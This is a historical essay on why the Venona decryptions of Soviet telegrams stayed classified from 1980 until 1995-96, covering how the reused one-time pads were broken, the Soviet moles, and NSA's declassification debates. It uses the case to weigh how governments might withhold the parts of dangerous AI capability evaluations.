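# The secrecy of Venona after 1980 and the case for withholding dangerous AI capability findings

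## What Venona was, and what an AI capability evaluation is

Venona was a United States codebreaking programme that read Soviet intelligence telegrams sent during and just after the Second World War. The US Army began it on 1 February 1943. The National Security Agency (NSA), which took over the Army's codebreaking, closed it on 1 October 1980. Its translations led investigators to Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg, who had spied on the atomic bomb project for Moscow, and to the British diplomat Donald Maclean. The government published none of these translations until 11 July 1995.

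Since June 2026 the US government has largely withheld the results of its tests of the most capable AI models. Those results are also knowledge about a danger, and officials may prefer not to describe how they obtained them. Venona is a finished case to compare with this practice, because its secrecy began and ended at known times and historians can now read most of what it covered.

### How reused key made the telegrams readable

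Cecil Phillips, one of the codebreakers, explained the Soviet system in an inset to Benson and Warner's *Venona* (1996), a volume of documents that NSA and the CIA published together. A Soviet clerk disguised each message in two steps. The clerk first used a codebook to replace every word or common phrase with a four-digit number, then added random digits, called the key, to those numbers from a printed pad. The receiver had a copy of the same pad and subtracted the key. A pad whose pages are each used only once is called a one-time pad.

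The clerk added digit by digit without carrying, so 8 plus 6 gave 4, not 14. In the invented example below, two clerks in different offices encipher two words each, and by mistake their pads contain the same key.

| | Telegram A, first word | Telegram A, second word | Telegram B, first word | Telegram B, second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | ship | Moscow | report | money |
| Code group | 8052 | 5629 | 3174 | 2490 |
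| Key | 6905 | 1738 | 6905 | 1738 |
| Group as sent | 4957 | 6357 | 9079 | 3128 |

An eavesdropper who has only telegram A cannot work out what 4957 means. Key 6905 turns it back into "ship", but key 1883 would turn it into "report", and for every other group in the codebook there is a key that would produce it. Since the key is random, no reading is more likely than another. A properly used one-time pad is therefore unbreakable, even for an opponent who has stolen the codebook.

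With telegram B in hand the position is different. Subtract 9079 from 4957, again digit by digit, and the result is 5988. Subtract the code group for "report" from the code group for "ship" and the result is also 5988. The key has dropped out. If P stands for a code group, K for the key and C for the group as sent, then

C(A) − C(B) = [P(A) + K] − [P(B) + K] = P(A) − P(B), with each digit taken modulo 10.

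The eavesdropper now knows the difference between two code groups, so a correct guess at one reveals the other, along with that stretch of the key. Suppose earlier work has shown that shipping notices often open with 8052. If telegram A is a shipping notice, the first group of B must be 3174, and the guess gains support if 3174 also appears often in other telegrams. A wrong guess, say 2490, would make B's first group 7512, which may appear nowhere else.

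Codebreakers call messages enciphered with the same key a "depth". The team at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia, had only depths of two, which most specialists of the time thought too little to work with. Lieutenant Richard Hallock found the first signs of duplicate key in October 1943, in telegrams about trade and wartime supplies. In November 1944 his colleagues found hundreds of places where a page of key from a pad of the KGB, the Soviet espionage service, matched a page behind a trade telegram. According to NSA's *VENONA*, an article in the agency's in-house almanac, Genevieve Feinstein worked out how to spot such matches. Soviet clerks were sending a group of key undisguised in each message, so two messages with the same group in the same position had to be in depth. The trade telegrams themselves were of little interest to intelligence officers, but NSA's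 *VENONA Historical Monograph #5* calls their help in breaking the KGB's telegrams absolutely critical.

Removing the key left messages that were still in code, and nobody at Arlington Hall had the codebook. The linguist Meredith Gardner reconstructed the codebook in use from 1944 by studying how its code groups were used. On 20 December 1946 he read part of a two-year-old telegram that listed scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. From 1953, after the main breakthroughs, a half-burnt captured codebook helped with older telegrams.

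It remains unclear why the Soviet Union printed duplicate pages. Phillips wrote that it printed more than 35,000 of them over a few months in early 1942, for unknown reasons. The NSA almanac attributes the duplication to the pressure of the German advance on Moscow, and adds that the printers sent the duplicates to distant users to make the weakness harder to exploit. A 2018 post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, cites a different account by the British codebreaker John Tiltman, who wrote that the Russians had allowed clerks to use each pad twice ever since they introduced pads in 1928. Tiltman may be right about the early years, but Phillips is the better source on the Venona telegrams because he worked on them, and he expressly ruled out extensive reuse by clerks.

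The printing error left only telegrams enciphered on duplicate pages open to decryption, and Soviet offices used up most of those pages between 1942 and 1944. The last known use was in June 1948, so telegrams sent after that could not be read.

### Dates, output and the "fifteen years"

Most of the telegrams date from 1942 to 1946, with a few from as early as 1940 and as late as 1948. The codebreakers' success varied widely by office and year. They could read 49 per cent of the telegrams that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, 15 per cent of those from 1943 and 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. For the KGB's Washington office in 1945, the share was 1.5 per cent. Even "readable" telegrams often have gaps.

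NSA kept analysts working on this fixed set of telegrams for decades because the FBI, the CIA and allied services were still following leads and hoped to identify the remaining cover names. According to NSA's standard history of the programme, the agency decided in 1978 to end the work on 1 October 1980. An internal evaluation in January 1980 supported the decision on the grounds that the material was old, investigation had become difficult, and analysts had exhausted the most important telegrams. Analysts still produced thirty-nine first-time translations in the last two years.

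An internal memo of May 1995, since declassified by NSA (2014), puts the total number of Venona translations at about 2,200. NSA's *Introductory History of VENONA and Guide to the Translations*, issued with the first release that July, repeats the figure. But William Crowell, the agency's deputy director, wrote of some 2,900 messages in his August 1996 foreword to Benson and Warner, and the fifth monograph gives approximately 3,000. According to a note in that monograph, the first count was lower because it omitted some telegrams that were not sent to or from the United States.

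The sizes of the releases support this. When it issued the second batch, NSA (1995) said that 1,800 of the supposed 2,200 translations were still to come, implying that about 400 were out. The third batch held more than 500, the fourth some 850 and the fifth well over 1,000. That makes at least 2,750, far above the earlier total of 2,200. NSA's *VENONA Historical Monograph #6* then added twenty-four that the agency had accidentally left out. About 3,000 is therefore the better figure, though it counts telegrams read in part.

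The common statement that Venona stayed secret for more than fifteen years after it ended is true of nearly all the translations, but not of the first ones released. Venona ended on 1 October 1980, and CIA's *Press Release on VENONA Documents* (1995) announced the first translations on 11 July 1995, fourteen years, nine months and ten days later. That release contained only forty-nine messages, fewer than one in fifty of the total. NSA dates the second release to 10 October 1995, just past the fifteen-year mark, and the fifth, which was supposed to complete the set, to 1 October 1996, exactly sixteen years after Venona ended.

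Crowell, in *Introduction to the VENONA Project*, counts the secrecy from an earlier date, describing a 50-year silence that includes the decades when analysts were still at work. There is an obvious reason to keep a codebreaking programme secret while it is running. The secrecy after 1980 is harder to explain, and it is the part relevant to AI test results, which a government may also keep secret long after the test is over.

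### Classification and declassification

Classification is a government's formal decision to restrict information because its release could damage national security. In the United States the rules come mainly from executive orders, which each president can rewrite. An authorized official marks a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to whether disclosure could be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. To read the document, a person must have the right level of clearance and need the document for official work. The most sensitive intelligence also requires separate permission, tied to a codeword. "Venona" was an arbitrary codeword of this kind, which officials stamped on a fairly small number of papers.

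These rules apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company that tests its own AI model is generally free to publish or withhold the results.

Declassification lifts the restriction, in whole or in part. The agency that classified a document usually decides whether to declassify it, but it must consult any other agency or allied government with a stake in the contents. Anyone can force a decision by requesting the record under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency must then release the record or cite an exemption, for instance that the record is properly classified, that another statute protects it, or that release would invade someone's privacy.

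The May 1995 memo shows what "in part" can mean. NSA had two pending FOIA requests for the Venona translations, and its staff sorted the records into four groups. They proposed to release the translations almost entirely, with some names removed, once Britain agreed. They proposed to withhold all of the intercepted telegrams and raw decrypts to protect "sources and methods", the standard term for how intelligence is obtained, as distinct from its content. They had reached no view on the worksheets and technical studies, since nobody had asked for them. Parts of a three-volume internal history seemed releasable.

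This was a sensible way to divide a secret, but the division was never complete, because publishing what the telegrams said also revealed something about how NSA had read them. A translation shows that American codebreakers defeated the cipher, and the gaps marked in the text show roughly how far they got.

### The five parts of an AI evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it usually does or what its developer allows. The evaluations discussed here test for dangerous abilities, mainly in cyberattack, biology, chemistry and cryptography. They are run by developers and by government bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute. The evaluator sets the model a task with a clear criterion for success, gives it tools and a budget, and lets it try many times.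 The evaluator often switches off the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests, to learn what someone who bypassed them could do with the model.

A model that succeeds in such a test has the ability. Failure is less conclusive, because the evaluator may have given the model poor tools or too little time.

In an invented example, a government laboratory builds a replica of a company's computer network, with forty machines and security software that watches for intruders and blocks known attacks. The laboratory gives a new model, M, the password of one ordinary employee and tells it to reach the payroll database. M makes twenty attempts without human help and succeeds in seven. The laboratory then has five things that it can publish or withhold separately.

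| Part | In the case of M |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | M can break into a defended company network unaided. |
| Score | Seven successes in twenty attempts; a typical success took nine hours and cost $300. |
| Test material | The replica network, the list of its weak points, the instructions to M, and the program that checks for success. |
| Harmful output | The record of M's commands, with working attack code for an unknown flaw in file-server software that real companies use. |
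| Threshold and decision | A rule that bars general release above a success rate of 25 per cent, and an order that limits M to vetted customers. |

The conclusion and the score both express what this literature calls a capability finding. A company deciding whether to spend more on security can act on the conclusion, but someone judging the laboratory's decision needs the score and the number of attempts. Seven in twenty is 35 per cent, well above the 25 per cent threshold. With so few attempts, though, the 95 per cent confidence interval for M's true success rate runs from about 15 to about 59 per cent, which includes the threshold. The decision may still be right, but it was closer than the conclusion alone suggests.

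The test material poses a different problem. Once the replica network is public, developers may train later models on it, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than skill. But if the network is withheld, outsiders cannot check whether "defended" fairly described forty machines that no human was guarding.

The harmful output is the only part that an attacker could use the same day, but the maker of the file-server software needs it to repair the flaw. A laboratory that withholds it from the public therefore still has to decide whether to withhold it from everyone, including the maker.

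As with Venona, publishing some parts of an evaluation can reveal others. Suppose the laboratory keeps its threshold secret but publishes scores and decisions. An earlier model succeeded in four attempts out of twenty and went on general sale, while M succeeded in seven and did not. If the score alone determines the decision, the threshold lies between 20 and 35 per cent, and results from further models can narrow the range. This matters to the US government, which classifies its own threshold of cyber capability under Executive Order 14409. A secret threshold gives officials some reason to withhold scores that would be harmless if published alone, and the same reasoning could extend to withholding the decisions too.

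The reasons for keeping Venona secret, if they apply to AI evaluations at all, may justify withholding some parts of an evaluation but not others, so each reason has to be checked against each part. In 1995, NSA's staff thought the need to protect sources and methods covered all of the raw intercepts but almost none of the text of the translations. Similarly, a good reason to withhold M's attack code may be no reason to withhold the finding that M can break into a company.

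## Who knew about Venona and who did not

Whether a secret is worth keeping depends on whom it is kept from as well as what it contains. A government can hide a programme from an adversary, from other parts of itself, or from its own public. Secrecy from an adversary stops the adversary from reacting, such as by changing a cipher or warning an agent. Secrecy inside the government, which officials call compartmentation, limits the number of people who could leak. Secrecy from the public is usually a by-product of secrecy from the adversary, since a foreign intelligence service can read anything that citizens can. That reason for keeping the public uninformed is much weaker if the foreign service already knows the secret.

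Moscow learned of Venona within a few years of the first decryptions. The United States shared knowledge of the program slowly and unevenly within its own government, and it did not release the translations to the public until 1995.

### What Weisband and Philby told Moscow

Moscow had a hint of the codebreaking before Arlington Hall had read any KGB telegrams. Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, apparently told Soviet contacts, perhaps in spring 1944, that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. Benson and Warner think the tip was too vague to alarm Soviet cipher specialists but may have worried their superiors. On 1 May 1944 KGB clerks began marking the starting point in the pad in a new way, which made duplicate pages easier to find.

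William Weisband was much better placed than Currie. Born in Egypt to Russian parents, he joined the US Army in 1942 and became a linguist in Arlington Hall's Russian section in about January 1945. By then he had worked for the KGB for years. In 1941 and 1942 he had collected aircraft secrets from Jones Orin York, a factory worker in California. York named him to the FBI in April 1950, and Weisband's employers suspended him in May. Weisband denied spying, and the government never charged him with espionage, but he went to prison for a year for contempt after missing a grand jury hearing.

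Nobody in the West has published Weisband's reports, so historians have had to infer their content from what he could see. Benson (1995) collected the memories of Weisband's colleagues in a Top Secret history, which NSA circulated to a small readership four months before the first public release. On 20 December 1946, Weisband stood behind Meredith Gardner and watched him extract the names of the atomic scientists. In 1947 he stayed after briefings to ask a cryptanalyst how the team had solved its depths. He also asked the section's secretary to show him anything interesting that crossed her desk.

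Accounts differ on when Weisband told Moscow that KGB messages were being read. Benson and Warner believe that Moscow had monitored the section through him since at least 1945, at first through sketchy reports, and that by 1947 he could have reported the break outright. *Secrecy* (1997), a history published by a government commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, puts his disclosure in the summer of 1948. That year, several other Soviet cipher systems went out of use that Arlington Hall had been reading or was about to read. But a US Navy study of October 1948 found no clear evidence of a leak and concluded that the changes were sensible Soviet precautions. Cecil Phillips, who reviewed the losses for the NSA history, thought Weisband had enough access to cause them all, but could not attribute any one of them to him with certainty. The timing of the changes is therefore weak evidence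 for when Moscow learned about Venona. The earlier date seems more likely, because Weisband had watched the breakthrough happen and had no obvious reason to wait eighteen months to report it.

Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and long-standing Soviet agent, could give Moscow more valuable information. He arrived in Washington in October 1949 as liaison to the FBI and the CIA, a post that entitled him to see actual translations. From April 1950 he also received a numbered series of reports from the British representative at Arlington Hall. The series had reached at least its twenty-ninth issue when he was recalled in June 1951. Notes from a KGB file, which Benson and Warner cite, indicate that by late September 1949, before he took up the post, Philby already knew that investigators had matched the cover name CHARLES to Klaus Fuchs.

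Philby was too late to save Fuchs, but in October 1949 Moscow began warning Fuchs's American contacts that they might have to flee. Morris and Lona Cohen, who had worked for the same networks, got away. Donald Maclean fled in May 1951, just as investigators closed in on him. Philby seldom visited Arlington Hall. Several books describe him looking over Gardner's shoulder as Gardner worked, but Benson thinks they confuse Philby with Weisband.

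### What Moscow could and could not work out

*Secrecy* argues that even after the Soviets learned of the programme, they could not know how many messages the Americans had decoded, or which ones. That may be true of what the Soviets learned from Weisband, but it is too strong for the period when Philby was in Washington and could read the translations.

He also saw the work at a productive time. In November 1951, a few months after he left, British analysts listed about 419 cover names from the telegrams between New York and Moscow. Four years later the list had grown to only about 482. The analysts had therefore already found most of what they would find in these telegrams, their richest source, and Moscow could have learned a good part of it. Putting real names to the cover names was harder. A study that the FBI sent to Gardner in June 1950 listed 64 cover names with a firm or tentative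 identification and 206 without.

After June 1951 Moscow had no known source inside the programme, which ran for another twenty-nine years. Until the early 1950s the analysts had worked almost entirely on one KGB system. They then broke into an older KGB system and the systems used by Soviet military and naval intelligence, and neither Philby nor Weisband was there to report these breaks. One telegram, from June 1943, describes an agent with the cover name ZVENO, who had just taken an Italian course in Virginia and was about to leave for England. The details closely fit Weisband's movements, although Benson rates the match only as possible. Analysts did not finish translating the telegram until 1979, twelve years after Weisband died.

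Moscow had printed the pads and had sent or received every telegram, so with good records it could in principle have listed the telegrams enciphered on duplicate pages. That list would have shown the most the Americans could have read, but not which telegrams they had copied, which pairs they had matched, or how much of each they could read. The analysts failed for thirty-seven years to read some passages that were exploitable. David Hatch (2022), NSA's historian, concludes in his article *VENONA* that the Soviets knew of the breakthrough almost from the start but probably did not know its extent.

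### Who learned of it inside the government

British liaison officers at Arlington Hall learned of the breakthrough before the FBI because Gardner kept his British counterpart informed as he worked. From 1948, Britain and the United States cooperated fully on the telegrams.

The Army had to tell the FBI eventually because, as Hatch explains, American law barred the military from domestic police work, including pursuing spies. In the summer of 1947, Gardner wrote up his findings for a handful of senior officers. One of them, Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence, then asked the FBI's liaison officer for a list of KGB cover names, and the FBI sent about 200. Benson and Warner date this request to late August or early September 1948, while *Secrecy* dates it to the same weeks of 1947. The earlier year must be right, since Benson and Warner also say that a second FBI agent, Robert Lamphere,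 was sharing the liaison work by spring 1948. In return for the translations, the FBI agreed never to disclose them or use them in court.

The CIA waited much longer. A few of its officers saw Gardner's early reports in 1948, through a joint centre with the Army and Navy. When the centre asked for more in early 1949, Clarke apparently told his staff to send nothing. CIA officer William Harvey received a formal briefing on 18 August 1952, and the agency got its first translations in 1953. Philby, and presumably Moscow, had begun receiving them more than three years earlier.

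Clarke had reason to be cautious. The telegrams showed that Soviet agents had penetrated the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence service from which the CIA had inherited people and a poor reputation for security. But while the Army kept the CIA out because it distrusted the agency as a whole, the leaks came from two spies to whom the Army had given access, a linguist and a liaison officer.

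Compartmentation also made it harder to find out what Moscow knew. The FBI agents who investigated Weisband did not know about Venona, and Lamphere, who knew a great deal about it, had no part in the case. The FBI never interviewed Gardner or Phillips about their former colleague. In July 1960 NSA's director of security attended a CIA briefing without knowing what York had told the FBI about Weisband ten years earlier.

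### Whether President Truman knew

Nearly all the important identifications were made while Harry Truman was president, from April 1945 to January 1953. In public he dismissed the charges against Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, as a "red herring", and he wrote in his memoirs that the country had been almost free of espionage during the war. The translated telegrams were evidence against both claims, and by June 1950 the FBI had matched Hiss to the cover name ALES.

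Benson and Warner cautiously conclude that Truman's denials suggest he either was never briefed on Venona or did not grasp its significance. They found it odd that nobody should have told him, but found no definitive evidence that anyone had. *Secrecy* quotes this passage in full but goes further. Near the beginning, it says it would "appear" that Truman was not told. Some thirty pages later, it says it seems "increasingly clear" that officials kept the whole project from him and from his attorney general, Tom Clark. The later statement omits the possibility that Truman was told but did not understand.

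Moynihan then asked the FBI to search its files, and it found a binder of thirty-six Top Secret documents, including an internal memorandum of 18 October 1949. According to the CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence (2000), Moynihan regarded this memorandum as proof that Truman was never told of the decryptions. It concerns a quarrel between Clarke, by then a general, and Admiral Earl Stone, the head of the new Armed Forces Security Agency. Stone wanted the president and the director of the CIA to know what the messages contained, and Clarke vehemently disagreed. They took the matter to General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who sided with Clarke and promised to tell the president himself if the contents ever required it.

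The memorandum is good evidence that the people in charge of the material had not briefed Truman by October 1949 and had no plan to do so routinely. It is weaker evidence about the next three years. It is an FBI official's record of what Clarke said, and by its account Bradley was free to speak to the president whenever he saw fit. Within nine months Fuchs had confessed and the FBI had arrested Julius Rosenberg, and Bradley might have thought either event reason enough to tell Truman. Jerrold and Leona Schecter argued in *Sacred Secrets* (2002) that he did. They relied heavily on Oliver Kirby, who had run the Russian section at Arlington Hall. Kirby was well placed to hear what Bradley had done, but he was recalling it about half a century later, and no contemporary record of such a conversation has come to light.

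Truman may also have had some of the results without knowing where they came from. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, often sent the White House allegations of Soviet espionage, and he wrote to Truman's aides in May and July 1950 as the atomic spy cases broke. Nobody knows how much of this reached Truman. Any claim that did would have looked much the same to him whether it was backed by a decrypted KGB telegram or a single informer, and he distrusted many of the people making such claims. On the present evidence, he probably did not know about the codebreaking before October 1949, and it is unclear whether he learned of it later. Benson and Warner think that Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, had almost certainly seen translations by November 1953, and that the Army may have briefed him as early as 1947, when he was its chief of staff.

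### The first public traces

The American public got its first clue in July 1948. Newspapers reported that Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet courier, had told a grand jury about a White House aide who learned during the war that American intelligence was close to breaking "the Russian secret code". She was describing Currie's tip. Benson and Warner write that the public heard virtually nothing more for almost thirty years.

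Public disclosure of Venona began several years before Robert Lamphere's memoir, *The FBI-KGB War* (1986), which *Secrecy* names as the first. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* (2026), a long review on an intelligence history website, lists earlier published accounts. David Martin described an American attack on Soviet ciphers in *Wilderness of Mirrors* in 1980, the year the programme closed. Nigel West gave a garbled account in 1982, crediting much of the work to Britain. Chapman Pincher used the name Venona in 1984.

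Lamphere's book mattered more than these because he had done the work himself. He explained how he and Gardner had used the telegrams to find spies. He also admitted that NSA did not want him to reveal certain aspects, and the word "Venona" does not appear in his index. According to Hatch, the government refused to let him reread the translations for his memoirs because they were still highly classified. Hatch dates this refusal to the early 1990s, which cannot be right because the book was published in 1986. In 1987, the retired British intelligence officer Peter Wright named the programme in *Spycatcher* and described its methods in some detail.

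By 1987, anyone could learn from library books that the United States had read KGB telegrams, roughly how it had done so, and which famous cases had followed. But describing the documents in a memoir did not legally declassify them, and officials who still held clearances could not discuss them.

Publication also changed less in practice than one might expect, because readers could not check what they read. Martin, Lamphere and Wright all reported that a burnt Soviet codebook recovered in Finland had given the codebreakers crucial help. In 1995 NSA denied that the codebook had been of any use before 1953. Benson traced part of the story to a different captured codebook, which Gardner kept to study KGB vocabulary and which had a mark like a bullet hole on one page. Coldspur finds the denial unconvincing. Whoever is right, NSA could not have corrected the story in 1986 without confirming that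 the programme existed. David McKnight, whose 1994 work covered Soviet espionage in Australia, had read Lamphere's and Wright's memoirs, found them jumbled and contradictory, and ended up crediting the codebreaking to the FBI.

A secret like this is better described as unconfirmed than unknown. People could repeat the claim that the telegrams identified Hiss, but neither they nor his defenders could read the telegram in question, see where it had gaps, or judge how well the details fitted him.

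### Was only the public in the dark?

*Secrecy* sums up the position after 1950: "It was the American public that did not know." That claim can be tested against the dates, provided that knowledge of the programme is distinguished from knowledge of its results.

| Group | Learned that Americans could read KGB telegrams | First saw translations |
|---|---|---|
| British liaison officers | By summer 1947 | 1948 at the latest |
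| Moscow | Probably 1947 or 1948, through Weisband | Autumn 1949, through Philby |
| FBI | August or September 1947 | 1948 at the latest |
| CIA | 1948, a few officers only | 1953 |
| President Truman | Disputed | No firm evidence that he did |
| The public | From 1980, in unofficial books | July 1995 |

Taken literally, the claim is wrong. In 1950 most of the CIA did not know about Venona, the State Department almost certainly did not, and the president may not have. *Secrecy* makes these points itself in the paragraphs that follow. Moynihan's real complaint was that the government kept a secret from its own side after the enemy had learned it, and the ignorance of the CIA and perhaps of Truman strengthens that complaint.

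Moscow knew of the programme but not all its results. This is a more serious objection, and the gap mattered in the early 1950s. Some 200 cover names were still unidentified, and the KGB would have liked to know which of its agents the FBI was close to naming. After Philby's recall, it had no known way to find out. The translations that analysts produced between 1951 and 1980 were probably entirely secret from Moscow.

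Because the KGB had written the telegrams and knew who its agents were, a published translation would have told it only that the Americans had read that particular message, and how much of it. An American reader would also have learned what the message said, for example that in November 1944 the KGB's New York office had reported on an agent called LIBERAL and his wife Ethel, aged twenty-nine.

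## Why Venona stayed classified after 1980, and what ended it

The best evidence of why NSA kept withholding the translations is a set of forty-one internal documents about the declassification of Venona, which the agency released in 2014. NSA's index dates the earliest to 20 April 1994, more than thirteen years after the programme closed. The documents show how officials defended the secrecy once outsiders had challenged it. They are weaker evidence of what officials thought in 1985, when the Soviet Union was still a main target of American codebreakers.

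Officials gave three reasons for the secrecy in these papers: they had to protect codebreaking methods, they needed Britain's consent, and publication could harm people named in the telegrams. A fourth explanation, that no rule required anyone to review the material, is an inference from how the agency behaved.

### Codebreaking methods and the raw telegrams

Officially, Venona stayed secret for so long to protect sources and methods. In *Remembrances of VENONA*, his speech at the first release, Crowell (1995) recalled expecting the story to become public once they needed less protection. The premise is that foreign governments could learn from published telegrams how American codebreakers work, and then make their own messages harder to read.

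The strongest objection is that the telegrams were already more than thirty years old when the programme closed. If an agency reveals that it has tapped a cable, the target stops using the cable and the agency loses a source. Publishing Venona could not have that effect, because Moscow could not take back the telegrams and its offices had stopped using the duplicate pages in 1948.

One argument for continued secrecy is that some of the agents were still unidentified. In PBS's 1999 *Interview with Robert Lou Benson*, Benson estimated that the telegrams to and from the United States had exposed at least 125 Americans as Soviet agents. About a hundred more cover names seemed to belong to unidentified Americans. One was PERS, apparently a physicist on the atomic bomb project, who appears in about five telegrams. Benson thought PERS might still be alive, in which case publishing a translation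 could have warned PERS.

Crowell's account of the closure weakens this reply. He said NSA stopped the work when it was no longer reasonable to expect that people named in the wartime telegrams were still alive or still spying. Leads too old to pursue probably no longer needed protecting. A few leads might have justified holding back particular telegrams, but publication could also have helped, since a former colleague might have recognised the person behind the cover name PERS from the details. When NSA published the telegrams, it left unidentified cover names in the text.

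A better reply is that codebreakers could use the same methods against other traffic. Benson said in the interview that Cecil Phillips made his discovery of November 1944 by writing out the first and last groups of some hundreds of telegrams and noticing that they contained too many sixes. In random key, each digit should make up about a tenth of the total. The surplus showed that the telegrams contained undisguised key, because adding key to code groups would have hidden the bias. Another country's pads might have a similar bias without its cipher office knowing, and an official there who read about the sixes would presumably check.

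How much NSA stood to lose in this way depended on who was still making such mistakes in 1980 or 1995, which outsiders cannot know. But every competent cipher office already knew the rule that the Soviet printers had broken, and readers of *Spycatcher* had known of the lapse since 1987.

The distinction NSA's staff drew in May 1995 between the raw material and the translations dates back to at least July 1994. According to NSA's *FOIA Appeals for VENONA Documents* (1994), representatives of several offices had agreed by then that releasing the raw telegrams, the decrypts (the Russian text that analysts had recovered) and some analytic papers would reveal methods and successes. NSA blacked out the next sentences before releasing the memo, so part of the argument is still secret.

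The distinction is reasonable for the raw telegrams. A translation shows that NSA recovered a certain sentence, but a specialist who compared the raw telegram with the decrypt could retrace the solution and judge how little material the codebreakers had needed.

This argument is less convincing for a Russian decrypt on its own, which has the same content as its English translation. M Best, writing for MuckRock, a website that helps people file requests for government records, asked NSA for both the raw telegrams and the Russian decrypts. NSA refused. Best then requested a formal declassification review, and eight months later NSA refused again, partly on the grounds that release might reveal its functions and activities. As late as 2017, the Russian texts were still Top Secret, even though the English versions were on the agency's website. The decrypts may contain analysts' marks that would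 reveal something about technique, but NSA has not offered that explanation.

Officials at first worried that even the translations could reveal codebreaking technique. Analysts had reissued many of them as they recovered more words, so a reader who compared versions could follow their progress. According to NSA's *Analytical notes for second VENONA release* (1995), the agency therefore planned to publish only the final version of each telegram. But it made exceptions almost at once. It released one telegram of May 1942 with both a barely readable passage from 1966 and a fuller version from 1969, after a specialist advised that the pair revealed progress but no technique. NSA's *Analytical notes for third VENONA release* (1996) records a broader concession. Rona Lerner, who wrote the notes, found more early versions attached to other messages, and a colleague she consulted said NSA did not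 have to protect them. If specialists saw little risk in letting readers compare versions, publishing only the final translation must have been even safer.

The argument from methods was probably stronger in the 1980s than these papers from the 1990s suggest. NSA's *More Declassification?*, a short article on the agency's history, says that the leaders of NSA and its British counterpart became willing in the 1980s to release papers from the Second World War. They still withheld Venona, presumably because the Soviet Union, unlike wartime Germany and Japan, was still an adversary whose traffic they wanted to read. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, that reason could no longer justify withholding the translations, although it might still justify withholding the worksheets.

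### The wait for British consent

Britain had been a partner in the work. An ally that shares secrets expects a say in whether they become public, and may share less in future if it does not get one.

An executive order signed by President Clinton in 1995 addressed this concern by allowing agencies to withhold foreign government information if its release could damage national security, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that in August 1995 the State Department went so far as to seek British agreement before it would release one letter.

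On 20 September 1994 NSA's deputy director ordered staff to obtain Britain's agreement before they began reviewing the translations. Three days later NSA wrote to its British counterpart, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), asking it to agree that the whole collection no longer needed protection. According to NSA's *Response to DCI on VENONA*, the agency was ready to start the review by 18 May 1995 but still had no agreement, nearly eight months after asking.

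Those eight months are less than a twentieth of the time between the end of the programme and the first release. The papers contain no sign that NSA had asked for Britain's consent earlier, so the need for consent does not explain why Venona stayed secret through the 1980s. Officials may have decided not to ask because they assumed Britain would refuse, but then the obstacle was their own untested assumption.

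GCHQ's reasons for taking so long are not public. The telegrams exposed Maclean and other British spies, which was embarrassing, but they could also reveal what the British had intercepted. For example, a New York telegram of January 1943 refers to a message from Stockholm that Phillips believed the British had intercepted. NSA consulted GCHQ about that reference before the second release.

After the releases began, GCHQ raised few difficulties. In December 1995 it cleared eleven messages about Maclean and British government activities. It then took on much of the work for the fifth release, which contained 1,358 messages. GCHQ reviewed 999 of them, about a third of the entire Venona collection, according to the counts in NSA's *Analytical notes for fifth Venona release* (1996).

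GCHQ also had translations that NSA lacked. In *gru messages*, an email to Crowell, Benson (1996) compared the two agencies' translations of telegrams between Moscow and Soviet military intelligence in London in 1940 and 1941. NSA had 65, and GCHQ had sent about 159. The additions included reports on a spy ring called the X Network, apparently inside the British armed forces, and an interview in which Fuchs described early atomic research. British cooperation therefore made the final release much more complete, although the wait for consent had delayed its start.

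### People named in broken messages

Benson wrote a one-page summary of Venona to accompany the reply of May 1995. Under the heading "Problems" he listed several well-known people. The KGB had planned to recruit Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's wife, "or somehow use her", and had similar plans for the journalist I. F. Stone. Arthur Goldberg, later a Supreme Court justice, appeared in an important espionage message, and Edward Levi, later attorney general, might appear in another. Benson stated that Goldberg and Levi were not Venona spies, but he considered the messages a problem because so much of the text was missing that readers would speculate about the gaps.

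The Roosevelt telegram illustrates the danger. The KGB's New York office sent it on 26 May 1943, and the codebreakers recovered it poorly (Benson, 1995, *DCI FYI*). It begins with a plan for "processing KAPITAN's wife". KAPITAN was President Roosevelt, and "processing" was KGB jargon for a stage in recruitment. The word "we" is followed by two unread code groups and then "her great friend Gertrude Pratt". Benson guessed that the missing words were something like "will use", but he acknowledged that no codebreaker could prove it. On his reading, the KGB hoped to reach Mrs Roosevelt through a friend, and neither woman would have had to know. If the missing words were "have instructed", Pratt would look like a Soviet agent.

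Analysts could also match a cover name to the wrong person. While preparing the third release, NSA discovered that, in one translation, analysts had attributed the columnist Walter Lippmann's cover name to David Greenglass, who had confessed to atomic espionage. The error did Greenglass little harm, but the reverse mistake would have made a famous journalist look like an atomic spy.

Even so, an agency can usually protect reputations by deleting names rather than withholding whole telegrams. FOIA's sixth exemption requires officials to weigh a person's privacy against the public interest, and NSA wrote rules for doing so. It generally left a real name in a telegram's text unless the surrounding words were missing or incriminating. If the name appeared only in a footnote, as the government's identification of a cover name, NSA usually removed it. It made exceptions for public figures, notorious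 people, Soviet citizens and people the FBI had already publicly linked to espionage.

The names NSA removed in July 1995 included those of Theodore Hall, a young physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the KGB under the cover name MLAD, and his friend Saville Sax. Benson then found both names in papers already in the FBI's public reading room, and NSA had to reissue seven translations.

Helen Koral's case was more awkward because one translation wrongly identified her cover name, ART, as that of her husband Alexander, whose name NSA was releasing (Lerner, 1996, *Release of Names in Venona Messages*). Deleting Helen's name to protect her privacy would have left a false statement about Alexander in the historical record. The deputy director decided to release her name and two others because of their historical importance, but he refused to release at least one other name.

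NSA was stricter about a list of suspected Communists that the OSS had drawn up and the KGB had obtained. It deleted every name except Donald Wheeler's, because other telegrams identified him as part of a spy ring. Being suspected by the OSS did not mean that a person had helped the KGB.

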